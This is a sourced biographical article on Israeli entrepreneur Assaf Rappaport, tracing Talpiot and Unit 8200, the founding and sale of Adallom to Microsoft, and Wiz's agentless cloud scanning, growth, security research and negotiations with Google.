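# Assaf Rappaport: career from Israeli military intelligence to Adallom, Microsoft and Wiz

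## Military service and Adallom, 2001 to 2015

Assaf Rappaport (born 1983) is an Israeli cybersecurity entrepreneur and the chief executive of Wiz, whose software looks for security weaknesses in the computing systems that businesses rent from cloud providers. Google completed its $32 billion cash purchase of Wiz in March 2026, the largest deal in Google's history according to *No. 7*, a September 2026 profile in The Jerusalem Post. Rappaport built Wiz with three people he had known since the army and had worked with at Adallom, a start-up that Microsoft bought in 2015.

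### Talpiot, Unit 8200 and Unit 81

Rappaport entered the army through Talpiot, a programme that each year puts about 50 of Israel's top-scoring mathematics and physics students through university during their military service. Two of his later partners, Ami Luttwak and Yinon Costica, were in the same intake. Fortune's profile *Inside the cybersecurity boom, strong team, and bold gamble that helped Wiz* (Lev-Ram, 2025) reports that the three met on a bus on their first day of service. In *From IDF Intelligence to a $32B Google deal*, published by the Israeli business paper Calcalist, Costica said the bus was going to the induction centre in July 2001. He spoke as if the whole team had been on board. Lev-Ram, who is more specific, writes that the fourth partner, Roy Reznik, met the others later, in Unit 8200, and this is probably right.

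Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's signals-intelligence and cyber unit, and many of its veterans go on to found security companies. Ynetnews' *Still rents, rides public transit* reports that Rappaport also served in Unit 81, a military intelligence unit that develops technology. None of these profiles describes what he worked on in either unit. The closest they come to an assessment is a compliment from Nadav Zafrir, who commanded 8200 at the time and now runs the security company Check Point. He told Lev-Ram that Talpiot graduates get attention anyway, and that a leader among them gets more.

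Rappaport began taking mathematics classes at Tel Aviv University at 15, while still at school. After the university studies that were part of Talpiot, he took a master's degree in computer science at the Technion, Israel's institute of technology, where his supervisor was Danny Raz, later dean of the computer science faculty (Technion, *Congratulations to Assaf Rappaport, a Graduate Of The Faculty*, 2025). He left the army in 2010 and joined the consulting firm McKinsey. According to Lev-Ram, he soon found that consulting did not suit him and left.

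### Founding Adallom

By 2012 all four had finished their service and wanted to start something together. Their idea, which drew on their time in 8200, was a tool for monitoring how employees use software as a service (SaaS). SaaS runs on the supplier's computers, and customers use it over the internet. Examples include Dropbox, Office 365 and Salesforce, where sales teams keep their customer records.

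SaaS is hard for a company's security team to monitor because the traffic can bypass the company's network. When a company kept its customer records on its own server, anyone working with them had to go through its network, where the security team could log and filter the traffic. An employee who opens Salesforce on a home computer connects straight to Salesforce, so the employer's firewall never handles the request. Adallom's November 2013 launch announcement, carried by Information Security Buzz, made this point under the heading "SaaS is Secure, Usage Isn't". The supplier may guard its servers well, but Fernandez, Yoshioka and Washizaki point out in *Cloud Access Security Broker (CASB)*, an academic description of this kind of product, that the customer remains responsible for protecting the data because the supplier does not understand what they mean. For example, the supplier has little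 basis for telling whether an export of 2,000 customer records is a quarterly report or a theft.

Adallom's name comes from the Hebrew *ad halom*, "up to here", according to Enterprise Times' *Microsoft buys Adallom for 320 million* (2015). Lev-Ram dates the expression to the 1948 Arab-Israeli war and translates it loosely as the last line of defence.

Adallom's first big investor was Sequoia Capital, the Silicon Valley venture capital firm. Gili Raanan, also a veteran of 8200 and then a partner in Sequoia's Israeli branch, telephoned Rappaport, who did not want to meet because he had heard that venture capitalists invest in a company and then replace its chief executive. Raanan told Calcalist that he persuaded him to meet, but Rappaport sent Reznik and Luttwak instead. Rappaport came the next day to a meeting with Sequoia's executives. Raanan recalls phoning him afterwards to say that the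 presentation was terrible, the idea was stupid and Sequoia would be happy to invest. They signed the deal on a napkin at a petrol station in Herzliya.

Doug Leone, then the head of Sequoia, was visiting Israel and met the team, probably at that same meeting. He told Lev-Ram that in a team of four, it usually becomes clear within 90 days that someone isn't contributing enough, but that here he found "four productive people", each with clearly defined strengths. Both men were speaking after the founders had become very successful, which may have made their accounts more flattering. Still, they agree that Sequoia was betting on the people, and Raanan, at least, thought little of the product.

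The napkin story belongs to Adallom, although the Jerusalem Post, citing Calcalist, places it in Wiz's first funding round in 2020. Raanan's own account in Calcalist ends with Microsoft buying the company three years later, which can only be Adallom. He also describes himself as a Sequoia partner at the time, and by 2020 he had left to start his own firm, Cyberstarts, which gave Wiz its first money. Sequoia's investment in Adallom became public in December 2012, a little under three years before the sale to Microsoft.

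Rappaport was chief executive, Luttwak chief technology officer and Reznik head of research and development, according to Globes' *Content security co Adallom raises $4.5m* (2012). Costica's position is less clear. Globes in 2012 and Microsoft in 2015 listed three founders without him, while the later profiles all list four, and Leone remembers four people in the room. He evidently joined the team early, whatever his formal title. Rappaport also gave large jobs to untested people, such as Yevgeny Dibrov, who ran sales and business development at 24 and later co-founded the security company Armis.

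That first round raised $4.5 million from Sequoia and the investor Zohar Zisapel. Pinchas Buchris, a former commander of 8200, chaired the advisory board. In January 2014 the venture firm Index Ventures led a second round of $15 million, in which Sequoia also invested. Globes' *SaaS security co Adallom raises $15m* (2014) lists the headquarters in Menlo Park, California, and the developers in Tel Aviv. By April 2015, when Adallom raised a third round of $30 million, the headquarters had moved to nearby Palo Alto. Hewlett-Packard, already a customer, invested in this round through its new venture arm. The round brought the total raised to $49.5 million, according to Globes' *Cloud security co Adallom raises $30m* (2015).

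### How a cloud access security broker works

The industry's name for Adallom's kind of product is a cloud access security broker: a system that watches and controls how an organisation's staff use outside online software. Adallom's engineers set out their design in a patent application in November 2014. Cohen, Moysi and colleagues (2015), in *Cloud Service Security Broker and Proxy*, describe a proxy, a relay server that stands between the user and the SaaS supplier and passes messages in both directions. Luttwak and Reznik are among the five inventors; Rappaport is not. (A patent application lists what the inventors want to protect, so some of these features may never have reached a customer.)

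The traffic first has to reach the proxy, preferably without installing software on the user's computer. Adallom used the login for this. Many SaaS suppliers let a business customer choose the server that verifies its users, and send each user's browser there to log in. An Adallom customer would choose the proxy as that server. The proxy passes the login to the company's existing login system and, if that system approves it, sends the user to the service through the proxy.

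The traffic then has to keep going through the proxy. The proxy adds its own domain name to the end of the service's address, so each request goes to the proxy, which fetches the page and delivers it. But web pages contain many links to the original address, and some are created only when a script runs in the browser. The proxy therefore rewrites the links in every page and modifies the scripts so that any address they generate also ends in the proxy's domain name.

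A user could still try to bypass the proxy and connect to the service directly. Cohen and colleagues list several ways to prevent this. The customer can set the service to accept connections only from the proxy's internet addresses. The proxy can encrypt the cookie, the data a service uses to recognise a logged-in browser, so that it works only through the proxy. If a service does not support redirected logins, the proxy can split the password, so that the employee knows one part and the proxy supplies the rest.

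From this traffic, the system records each user's actions, along with the type and identity of the device, its location, the browser, the service's response, the time and the amount of data. Over a learning period, it uses these records to build a profile of each user's usual hours, places, devices and applications, and of how often and in what order the user does things. An anomaly engine then compares new activity with the profile. It can flag a login from a new place or a single operation that happens far more often than usual for that user. It can also flag a sequence of steps that look harmless individually, such as logging in and immediately moving files out.

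These signals feed a risk score. Microsoft filed a follow-up patent application after it bought the company, and it explains the score more plainly than the earlier one. In *Method and System for Protecting Cloud-Based Applications Executed in a Cloud Computing*, Cohen, Moysi and colleagues (2016) define the score as a weighted function of separate risk levels for the data in the application, the users and devices that can reach it, the supplier's own security practices, and how much control the supplier gives its customers. Depending on the score, the system can raise an alert, block access, suspend the user or remove some of the user's permissions.

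Suppose a thief has a sales representative's password and wants the customer list. The representative normally opens 5 or 10 records at a time, on weekdays, from a work laptop in Tel Aviv. The thief logs in at three in the morning from an unfamiliar computer in another country. Salesforce treats this as an ordinary session because the password is correct, but the login passes through the proxy, which records the new device, new location and odd hour. A business trip could explain any one of these, and the customer may have set the system only to log them. Then the thief requests 2,000 records, at least 200 times the usual number. The score jumps, the proxy stops relaying Salesforce's responses, and the security team gets an alert with the account, device and location. Tal Klein, Adallom's head of marketing, used these record counts to explain the product in VCPost's *US security startup Adallom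 bags $15M in Series B funding* (2014).

Because Adallom's system relayed users' traffic, a failure of the relay could stop their work. Customers could choose to have the system "fail open", which sent users directly to the service without monitoring, or "fail closed", which blocked access. *Microsoft to Bolster Office 365 Security with Proxies* (Fulton, 2016) reported that the integration was not seamless and that customers had to install software in their own data centres. Fulton may have meant the version that ran in a customer's private cloud, since Adallom also sold the product as an online service.

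Another selling point was that Adallom could find software the security team did not know about. By 2015 customers could use it to assess the risk of more than 13,000 cloud applications that their staff might have adopted without asking.

### What Adallom's researchers found

Early in 2014, the company's research group, Adallom Labs, published a real case. According to its report, which Information Security Buzz republished, a single user at a customer viewed hundreds of Salesforce pages within a few seconds, and Adallom's system alerted the customer's security team. Such alerts were common and usually meant that a salesperson was copying the contact list. But this employee knew nothing about the activity, and the work computer was clean.

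The logs pointed to a different machine, an old Windows XP computer used mostly at night and on weekends. It belonged to the employee's spouse, and the employee sometimes worked on it. The computer was infected with a variant of Zeus, a malicious program that criminals mostly use to steal from online bank accounts. Someone had reconfigured this copy to wait for a Salesforce session. Once the employee had logged in, the program crawled through the whole account and copied it, without using a stolen password or exploiting a flaw in Salesforce.

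Adallom used the case to promote monitoring, and the case partly supports it, since by Adallom's account no other defence at the customer or at Salesforce caught the attack. The speed of the page views revealed the attack. The device and the time need not have looked unusual, because the employee had used that computer at those hours before. The alert did not save the data, as the researchers found that the infected machine held a copy of everything in the company's account. When they published, they had not established who was behind the attack.

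A second finding was a flaw in Microsoft Office 2013. Microsoft (2013) issued a security update for it in December 2013 and thanked Noam Liran of Adallom for reporting it. When a user opened an Office file on a malicious website, the site could obtain the user's access token, which a program presents after login so that the user need not retype the password. An attacker could then use the token to act as that user on the organisation's SharePoint site, which held its shared documents. Liran had found that a short header in his server's reply, identifying it as SharePoint, was enough to make Word send the token. Microsoft rated the flaw "Important", one step below its top grade, and said it knew of limited, targeted attacks already using it.

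Adallom also studied over a million business accounts on four SaaS services between October 2013 and October 2014. It found that 11% had been inactive for three months, according to SecurityWeek's *Zombie SaaS Accounts Put Enterprises at Risk*. Companies were paying for these accounts, and no regular user would have been there to notice an intruder.

### The sale to Microsoft

Microsoft announced on 8 September 2015 that it had bought Adallom, nearly two months after the Israeli press first reported a deal. It did not disclose the price. Most later accounts, including Lev-Ram's and Calcalist's, give $320 million, but the figure was disputed at the time. Darrow (2015), in *Microsoft finalizes Adallom deal at last*, cited one source who said that Microsoft was paying $250 million, rising to $320 million if Adallom met certain targets, and another who said that $250 million was the whole price.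 Even the lower sum is about five times what investors had put in. Darrow's first source also said that Microsoft wanted assurance that Adallom could become a $10-million-a-year business. If that is right, Microsoft is unlikely to have bought Adallom for its revenue.

In its announcement, Microsoft justified the acquisition by the growing importance of user identity. Because company data was spread over many online services and staff reached them from phones and home computers, the user's login had become "a critical control plane", the point at which a company could still decide who could access what. Microsoft already sold tools for managing logins. Adallom would show what people did after logging in, both in Office 365 and in other companies' products such as Salesforce, Box, Dropbox and ServiceNow.

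That last part was open to doubt, because Microsoft competes with several of those suppliers. Forrester's *Microsoft Acquires Cloud Access Security Intelligence vendor Adallom*, an analyst's note on the deal, listed among its open questions how well Adallom would keep working with non-Microsoft software. Adallom said it would continue to support such software. Microsoft began selling the technology the following year as Microsoft Cloud App Security, and all four founders went to work for Microsoft.

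## Microsoft and the founding of Wiz, 2015 to 2020

### Adallom inside Microsoft

Microsoft Cloud App Security, the product that Adallom became, went on general sale in April 2016. *Microsoft Cloud App Security is Now Generally Available* (Harris, 2016) described its two main parts. The first searched a company's traffic logs to find out which online services its staff used. The second controlled the services that the company had approved through their application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. A security product can use an API to get records of users' activity directly from Salesforce or Box, so it does not have to relay users' traffic as Adallom's proxy did.

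The founders had to simplify Adallom's product to make it work for Microsoft's customers. In *How the Wiz cofounders turned a longstanding friendship* (2023), an interview published by Wiz investor Insight Partners, Luttwak estimated that they removed about 75% of its features. The same article reports that Microsoft eventually deployed the product to 100 million users. That figure may be too high for Adallom's product alone, because Rappaport had given the same number in 2019 for all of his security group's products combined.

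Rappaport ran that group, called Cloud Security, from Israel. It included Adallom and two other Israeli start-ups that Microsoft had bought, Aorato and Secure Islands, and grew to hundreds of people within about two years.

How much the group sold is less clear. Lev-Ram writes that it went "from nothing to a $1.5 billion business", but names no source. The founders give lower figures. Rappaport wrote on Facebook in December 2019 that the group's "activity volume" had passed $1 billion, and Luttwak told Insight Partners that Microsoft had no security sales when they arrived and about $1 billion a year when they left. The $1 billion figure is better supported, although both men have an interest in a high number and "activity volume" may not mean revenue. The claim that sales started from nothing is also doubtful, since Microsoft already sold some security products when it bought Adallom. Even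 sales well below $1 billion, though, would far exceed the $10 million a year that Microsoft reportedly hoped to get from Adallom.

### Head of research and development

Microsoft made Rappaport head of its Israeli research and development in January 2018, when he was 34. Globes' *Microsoft names Assaf Rappaport head of Israel R&D* (2018) and Baumer's *Microsoft Taps Cloud Security Executive as New Head of Research in Israel* (2018) both reported the appointment on 18 January. His predecessor, Yoram Yaacovi, had announced in September 2017 that he was leaving. Some later profiles mistakenly put the appointment much earlier. Lev-Ram writes that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, asked Rappaport to take the post shortly after the 2015 purchase, and Calcalist also places the appointment straight after the sale.

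The confusion may come from an earlier meeting. *The Wizard of Wiz*, a Forbes profile (Konrad, 2023), places that meeting at the closing of the Adallom deal. Nadella told Rappaport, "I'm here to set the rules, and you're here to break them." The job at that point was the cloud-security unit.

The new post covered about 1,000 people in Herzliya, Haifa and Nazareth, and Rappaport kept his cloud-security job. Shelly Landsmann was Microsoft's general manager for Israel, although Ynetnews has called Rappaport chief executive of Microsoft Israel. When he resigned, Rappaport wrote that the centre had grown by more than 50% in two years, to over 1,500 employees, which fits Baumer's starting figure of about 1,000. He also mentioned new offices in Tel Aviv, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel R&D head quits to found startup*.

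In July 2018, after the Israeli government refused to support surrogacy for gay people, Rappaport announced that Microsoft would give 60,000 shekels to employees who began a surrogacy process. Konrad reports that Rappaport's superiors had not known the announcement was coming. Many other technology companies then backed the protest against the government's refusal. In June 2019, Rappaport began moving contract workers at the centre into direct employment.

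The founders say these years taught them how to build for large companies and sell to them. At Adallom they had agreed to every customer request, according to *Cloud Captains*, a profile by Index Ventures, another of their investors. This got features out quickly but left code that was hard to maintain. At Microsoft, a product had to work for an enormous number of customers without a complicated installation. Luttwak concluded that start-ups should not try to win by having the most features. The founders also saw how security teams at Microsoft's big customers worked. Rappaport said in Wiz's launch announcement (2020) that these teams struggled with the complexity of their existing cloud-security tools.

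### Leaving Microsoft

Rappaport announced his resignation on 18 December 2019 and said he would found a start-up. He told Konrad that on his first flight back from Microsoft's headquarters he had listed on a napkin what he wanted to accomplish there, and that he left once he had finished the list. His group built security for Azure, Microsoft's own cloud, but many customers also rented from Amazon or Google. He also left because he wanted to sell to customers of all three clouds, an idea he called the "Switzerland" of cloud security.

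The other three founders left at about the same time, and then the pandemic began. "It felt like the most horrible decision ever," Rappaport said at a conference in July 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Fortune dates the decision to March 2020, but by then he had already resigned and raised money, so he was describing how it felt once the lockdowns started.

He also said at the conference that nobody answered the founders' calls. This can't have lasted long. Raaz Herzberg, their first product manager, recalls 10 to 15 meetings a day with possible customers that spring. Rappaport himself gave Spitzer a different account in *With a Little Help From Their Friends*, a company history published by Sequoia, saying that meetings that once took weeks to arrange now took hours or days because everyone had moved to video calls.

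### Beyond Networks

The company was first called Beyond Networks, and its first idea was a tool for securing networks in the cloud. Orbach (2020) reported the first funding round on 9 February 2020 in *Former Microsoft Exec Assaf Rappaport's New Startup Raises $21 Million*, citing one anonymous source. Sequoia and Gili Raanan's firm, Cyberstarts, invested before there was a product. Doug Leone, who joined the board for Sequoia, writes in *Wiz and Google* that the founders "didn't know exactly what the something new would be". Rappaport, Luttwak and Reznik took the same roles as at Adallom, and Costica was in charge of product.

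Herzberg had met Rappaport on Microsoft's staff shuttle bus. At Beyond Networks she sat in on the founders' calls with chief information security officers, who buy security software for large companies. They kept saying the idea sounded interesting, but after about two weeks she still could not tell the engineers what to build, and assumed she was the only one who didn't understand. In the Lenny's Podcast episode *Raaz Herzberg*, she says she finally admitted this, which led to a five-hour discussion among the founders. They dropped network security and returned to cloud security, which most of the team had built before and had meant to avoid. Rappaport confirms her part in Ynetnews' *Wiz will be the biggest company of its field in the world*, and says the problem was with the founders, not with her.

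Stephen Ward, then the security chief of the retailer Home Depot, was blunter than most of the executives. Shardul Shah of Index Ventures had introduced him to the team, and a few minutes into the pitch Ward told them that it was a bad idea. He already paid for many security products and did not want another narrow one. He wanted a single product that could replace several of them, and scan and secure everything Home Depot had in the cloud. The team later came back with such a product and a new name, Wiz, and Home Depot bought it. (Ward afterwards invested in Wiz, so he has some stake in the story.)

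Lev-Ram dates Ward's first meeting to the autumn of 2020, which is probably too late. Herzberg places the change of direction within weeks of March, and the retailer Costco was already trying Wiz that summer. Ward's criticism most likely came in the spring and was one of several that pushed the founders in the same direction.

Rappaport and his colleagues called the new plan the "suicide plan". Established companies and well-funded start-ups already sold cloud security. Customers would have to replace tools they had already paid for, so Wiz had to be much better. The founders chose the new name partly because it was vague. Rappaport told Spitzer that he did not want the paperwork of another name change if they had to switch products again.

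### How agentless scanning works

Adallom monitored the use of SaaS. Wiz inspects the machines, databases and storage that a company rents from a cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services or Azure, to run its own software.

The older way to inspect a server is to install an agent, a small program that runs on it and reports what it finds. Each server needs its own agent, which uses some of the server's computing power, and several teams may have to approve the installation. A company also cannot install agents on servers it has forgotten, and Scott Piper, a researcher at Wiz, told Index Ventures that large companies often do not know what servers they have.

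Agentless scanning gets its information through the cloud provider instead. The customer gives Wiz read-only access to its cloud account, and Wiz uses the provider's APIs to list the account's machines and databases, the network rules that determine who can connect to them, and the permissions of each user and machine. The provider needs these records to run the account and bill for it, so they include machines the customer has forgotten.

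An inventory does not show what is inside a machine, so the scanner analyses a copy of the machine's disk, called an image. Because a cloud machine's disk is data in the provider's storage, the scanner can examine the copy elsewhere while the machine keeps running. It can identify the programs and versions on the disk and compare them with published lists of known flaws. Spitzer also mentions log files, which record activity in the account.

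This made Wiz quick to try. Bogomil Balkansky, a partner at Sequoia, told Spitzer that customers began to see results in 15 minutes. As an investor, Balkansky had an interest in Wiz's success, but Costco's security chief, Jon Raper, gave Konrad a similar account. He said he had Wiz running across all of Costco's internal applications and databases within a day.

Spitzer credits Wiz with pioneering the agentless approach, but its early competitors included the Israeli company Orca Security. Orca sued Wiz for patent infringement in 2023, and Wiz called the accusations baseless. Rappaport explained Wiz's advantage more modestly than Spitzer did, saying that the company had learned from other companies' mistakes.

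### The security graph

He thought one of those mistakes was selling a separate tool for each part of the cloud. Each tool produced its own list of problems, and security teams had to work out how the lists were related. Wiz's first product checked for known software flaws, unsafe settings, network exposure and excessive permissions together. The industry now calls a product that combines such checks a cloud-native application protection platform (CNAPP).

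Wiz connects the results in its security graph, a map of the customer's cloud. The points on the map include machines, user accounts, databases and flaws. The links show how these relate, such as which machines the internet can reach, which flaws each machine has, and which accounts can read a database. The idea came from an early engineer who had drawn such a map on his screen. Rappaport walked past, asked what it was, and saw that it could show customers how their problems were connected. Wiz stores the graph in Amazon Neptune, a ready-made database service for graphs. According to Luttwak, using Neptune saved Wiz from needing 50 engineers to build its own database.

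Suppose a company rents 1,000 machines. Of these, 200 run an old version of a program with a known flaw that lets an outsider run commands, 20 accept connections from the internet, and 30 have permission to read the customer database. Only one machine is in all three groups. If a separate tool checked for each condition, the security team would get 250 findings, with little to show which ones to deal with first.

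That machine is open to the internet, so an attacker can find it from anywhere and use the flaw to run commands on it. Because the machine has permission to read the customer database, the attacker's commands can read it without a password. The database itself may have no flaw and no connection to the internet, so a tool that checked only the database might find nothing wrong.

The graph turns this into a search for a path from the internet to a machine, through a flaw, and along a permission to customer data. An engineer can break the path at any link by closing the machine to the internet, updating the program or withdrawing the permission, whichever is quickest. The other 199 machines still need the update, but most can wait. Some may be urgent too, because an attacker who gets into one machine can often use it to reach others inside the network. The search also has to follow these longer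 paths.

Luttwak compared the problem to securing an office building with thousands of windows and hundreds of doors. In his analogy, Wiz checks them all, then points out the unlocked ones nearest the ground or a fire escape.

### What agentless scanning misses

A copied disk shows a machine as it was when it was copied, but not which programs are running now or what they are connecting to. If an attacker breaks in after one scan and leaves before the next, the scanner may find only traces on the disk or in the logs. The scanner also cannot stop an attack, because it has no software on the machine.

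Wiz's competitors emphasised this limitation, but supporters of agentless scanning acknowledged it too. A Cloud Security Alliance article arguing for the method still recommended agents as a last line of defence against active threats. The software company JFrog gives an example in *Connect Wiz for Agentless Runtime Integrity*, its guide to using Wiz's data in its own product. With agentless data alone, JFrog can check whether a running application's image matches the original, but it needs installed sensors to monitor individual processes.

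In 2023 Wiz added an agent of its own, the Runtime Sensor. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets small programs observe activity in the operating system's core. Wiz designed the sensor to report running processes, network connections and file activity as they happen. The first version ran on Kubernetes, a system for managing applications across many machines. A later version worked on any Linux machine and could block some activity automatically.

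Konrad called the sensor "a tacit nod" to the kind of installed software that Wiz had set out to replace. That is fair, but customers could still scan their whole account without installing anything, and could add sensors to the machines they wanted to watch continuously.

### The first $100 million

Wiz had a working product by October 2020 and about $3 million in sales by the end of that year. On 9 December, nine months after writing its first code, it publicly announced its launch and $100 million in funding from Index Ventures, Sequoia, Insight Partners and Cyberstarts. *Wiz, founded by former Microsoft Israel R&D head, raises $100 million* (Ravet, 2020) reports that all except Insight had also backed Adallom, although Raanan of Cyberstarts had done so while at Sequoia.

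Wiz described the whole $100 million as its Series A, the first large round after the initial "seed" money. Konrad counts $20 million of seed money and an $80 million Series A. Wiz's total probably included the money from February, which would reconcile the two versions.

Teddie Wardi, a managing director at Insight, almost declined to speak to the founders because the round was so large for such a young company. He changed his mind during an hour-long call in which he questioned Rappaport about the technology and found that Rappaport knew it in more detail than a chief executive needs to. By then, Wiz had also signed two large multinational customers. The Series A valued the company at $400 million, more than 130 times its sales for the year.

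## Wiz's growth and the sale to Google, 2021 to March 2026

### From $1 million to $700 million a year

Wiz began 2021 with 40 employees and very little revenue. In the summer of 2022, Rappaport announced in a Wiz post, *$100M ARR in 18 months*, that the company's annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of its current subscriptions, had grown from $1 million in February 2021 to $100 million in about July 2022. By then Wiz had over 400 employees, and its customers included more than a quarter of the Fortune 100, the 100 American companies with the highest revenue.

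Rappaport called this the fastest growth to $100 million of any software company. He said the previous record was 20 months, set by the payroll company Deel. The margin is only two months, so the claim depends on when each company started counting. The starting figure also looks low, because Wiz had about $3 million in sales by the end of 2020, though some of those sales may have covered several years or subscriptions that had not yet begun. Even growth from $3 million to $100 million in that time would be exceptionally fast.

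ARR reached $350 million by the end of 2023, according to the newsletter softwareanalyst, in *How Wiz Became the Fastest Software Company to Hit $500M*. Lev-Ram gives the same figure for the spring of 2024. The latest figure before the sale is for March 2025, when annualised revenue was over $700 million and growing at 70% a year, according to a source familiar with the talks cited in *The politics behind Google's $32B acquisition of Wiz*, in CTech, Calcalist's English edition. That would mean about $410 million a year earlier, which fits the other two figures. Wiz was a private company, so all of these numbers depend on what it and people close to it chose to disclose.

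Investors' valuations of the company rose just as steeply:

| Date | Valuation | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | $400 million | Series A |
| April 2021 | $1.7 billion | Funding in the first half of 2021 |
| Second half of 2021 | $6 billion | Series C |
| February 2023 | $10 billion | Series D, which raised $300 million |
| May 2024 | $12 billion | Last valuation before Google's first offer |
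| By March 2025 | $16 billion | Last valuation before the sale |

Rappaport gave the 2021 figures in the titles of an article cited on Wikipedia's *Assaf Rappaport* page and a post listed on Wiz's page of the same name. The last two figures come from McKay's *Google Acquires Wiz for $32B in Record-Breaking Cloud Security Deal*.

### Selling to large companies first

New software companies usually start with small customers, who decide quickly, and work up to large ones. Gili Raanan advised the founders to skip the small customers if they could win large contracts immediately. They drew up the "Wiz 100", a list of the companies they most wanted as customers, and Rappaport began trying to reach the people who ran them.

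He did this largely through his investors. "No CEO has ever asked me for more introductions than Assaf has," Doug Leone of Sequoia told Lev-Ram. Leone found it a nuisance because each call used up a favour, but he said every one produced a happy customer. After the foundation of Howard Schultz, the former head of Starbucks, invested in Wiz, Rappaport gave Schultz a list of 10 chief executives he wanted to meet, including those of Nike and Domino's.

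Wiz could make good use of introductions to potential customers because its product was quick to try. Erik Hart, the security chief of the property company Cushman & Wakefield, said his team had useful information within an hour of setup. Wiz also benefited in late 2021, when researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a logging component used in much business software. Companies urgently needed to know which of their machines contained it. In his 2022 post, Rappaport wrote that Wiz had let customers such as the investment firm Bridgewater find every affected machine at once and see which were most at risk.

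After Home Depot's purchase, Wiz made deals with Morgan Stanley, BMW and Mars. By 2025 it had sold to half of the Fortune 500, according to Lev-Ram. Google (2026) makes the safer claim that Wiz's customers include half of the Fortune 100, a much smaller group.

Rappaport kept giving people jobs they had no obvious background for. Raaz Herzberg, the product manager who had admitted she didn't understand the first product, became chief marketing officer although she had never worked in marketing.

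### What Wiz's researchers found

Wiz employs researchers who look for flaws in cloud services and publish what they find. This helps the services' users, and it's also advertising.

In August 2021 Wiz disclosed ChaosDB, a flaw in Microsoft's Azure database service, Cosmos DB. It was Wiz's first famous discovery, and it embarrassed Microsoft, the founders' former employer. Wiz's *How we broke the cloud with two lines of code* (2021) describes "complete, unrestricted access" to the accounts and databases of several thousand Azure customers, including many Fortune 500 companies. Wiz thought the flaw so severe that it held back the full details until a conference later that year, to give Microsoft and its customers time to deal with it. The affected customers were the kind of company on Rappaport's list, and the case gave them a reason to want a security supplier independent of their cloud provider.

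The second discovery concerned DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that had attracted worldwide attention in January 2025 with a cheap and capable model. According to Wiz, its researchers looked for DeepSeek systems that outsiders could reach and found about 30 web addresses, most of them harmless, such as the chatbot and a status page. They then checked ports (numbered connection points on a server) other than the two that websites normally use, and found two open ports that led to a database that required no password.

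Anyone could type commands into the database through a web page. The researchers listed its tables, one of which held over a million log entries dating from 6 January. The logs included users' chats in plain text, secret keys that programs use to identify themselves, and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Depending on the settings, an intruder might also have been able to copy passwords and files from the server. The researchers did not try this, because they limited themselves to finding out what was there. They told DeepSeek, which quickly closed the database.

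Wiz concluded that people worry too much about futuristic AI threats, while "the real dangers often come from basic risks" such as a database left open by accident. DeepSeek's open database, which Wiz found within minutes, is a good example. But one example can't show how these risks compare with others, and Wiz sells protection against this kind of mistake.

### The 2023 protest and Wiz's money

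In January 2023 Benjamin Netanyahu's government proposed to limit the Israeli Supreme Court's power to strike down laws and to give the governing coalition more control over choosing judges. Opponents called the plan a judicial coup. Many people in the technology industry argued that investors would not trust a country whose courts could not restrain its government. Rappaport helped lead the industry's protest, although he told Lev-Ram that he had no political ambitions.

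Rappaport also acted on the argument, announcing that the $300 million Wiz had just raised would not enter Israel. Technion's *CS Graduate and Wiz Founder* (2023), which summarises a Calcalist report of 2 February, quotes him as hearing from entrepreneurs "who are secretly taking money out of the country". His announcement mattered partly because it was public, when most of them were acting quietly.

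Netanyahu replied to such warnings by insisting that the reform would strengthen the economy. His supporters accused the protesting executives of using their companies for politics and causing the damage they predicted. The second accusation has some force, since a well-known company that announces it is keeping its money abroad can make other investors nervous. But an executive who believes the company's money is at risk has a duty to its shareholders to protect it.

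Rappaport returned to the subject in September 2026, when he gave the broadcaster Roni Kuban his first interview with Israeli media for years. Gilad (2026), in *אסף רפפורט*, a Globes report on the interview, quotes him as saying that taking Wiz's money out of Israel was the right business decision in hindsight. This is hard to check, because Wiz prospered afterwards but might have done so with its cash in Israeli banks too. The Supreme Court also struck down the main law that the government passed in 2023, so the danger Rappaport had in mind never fully arrived.

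Rappaport still has confidence in Israel as a place to build companies. In May 2026 he called Google's purchase of Wiz a major vote of confidence in the country during wartime, according to a story listed in CTech's *Assaf Rappaport*. This is compatible with the 2023 decision, which was about where to keep cash, because Google was buying a product and the people who made it.

### The $23 billion refusal

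Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, emailed Rappaport in March 2024 to express interest in Wiz, but Rappaport missed the message. In May, at a security conference in San Francisco, someone close to both companies told him that Google wanted to talk and suggested he check his inbox. He and Yinon Costica went straight from the conference to Google's offices in Mountain View, where they met Pichai and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Less than a month later, Google offered $23 billion for Wiz, about twice its latest valuation.

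Rappaport turned it down in late July. He told Lev-Ram that the founders had "some natural reservations" and that everything was moving very quickly. Until then he had been preparing Wiz for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. Few Israeli founders had taken a company that far, and he wanted to keep Wiz independent.

Another reason, which Rappaport has emphasised less, was the risk of regulatory opposition. People familiar with the talks told CTech that Wiz's executives feared competition regulators would block the deal, as had happened to Adobe's $20 billion attempt to buy the design-software company Figma in 2023. Google was already fighting the US Department of Justice in court over its dominance in search and advertising. Some of Wiz's largest investors expected Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, to oppose the purchase.

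A blocked deal can seriously damage the company being sold, which may wait a year or more while customers delay purchases, staff leave and IPO plans are on hold. To cover this risk, the buyer can promise to pay a reverse termination fee if regulators stop the deal. Google offered about $2 billion, nearly 9% of the price. Wiz thought this was too little, even though the law firm Fenwick & West found that such fees averaged 4% to 7% in large deals signed in 2023.

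These accounts fit together. An IPO was a real alternative, and it looked better while the sale seemed likely to fail.

### The envelope and the $32 billion agreement

Wiz kept growing and bought other companies. In November 2024 it bought Dazz, an Israeli start-up led by Merav Bahat, for $450 million, according to Lev-Ram. Dazz's software traced security flaws to the code that caused them and helped developers fix it. Wiz's graph showed customers which problems to deal with first, and buying Dazz let it offer more help in fixing them.

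Google's Pichai and Kurian stayed in friendly contact with Wiz's executives for the next eight months, according to the technology news site The Information, and other bidders also made offers. Google tried again to buy Wiz in the autumn of 2024, while Wiz was still considering an IPO.

Rappaport told Kuban in 2026 that he had received a higher offer, $30 billion written on an envelope, and had refused it at once. Gilad places this after the $23 billion refusal but gives no date. Neither Lev-Ram nor CTech's account of the negotiations mentions it, so for now Rappaport's word is the only evidence for it. It may have been an informal bid during the final talks, which would explain why the earlier accounts mention no offer between $23 billion and $32 billion.

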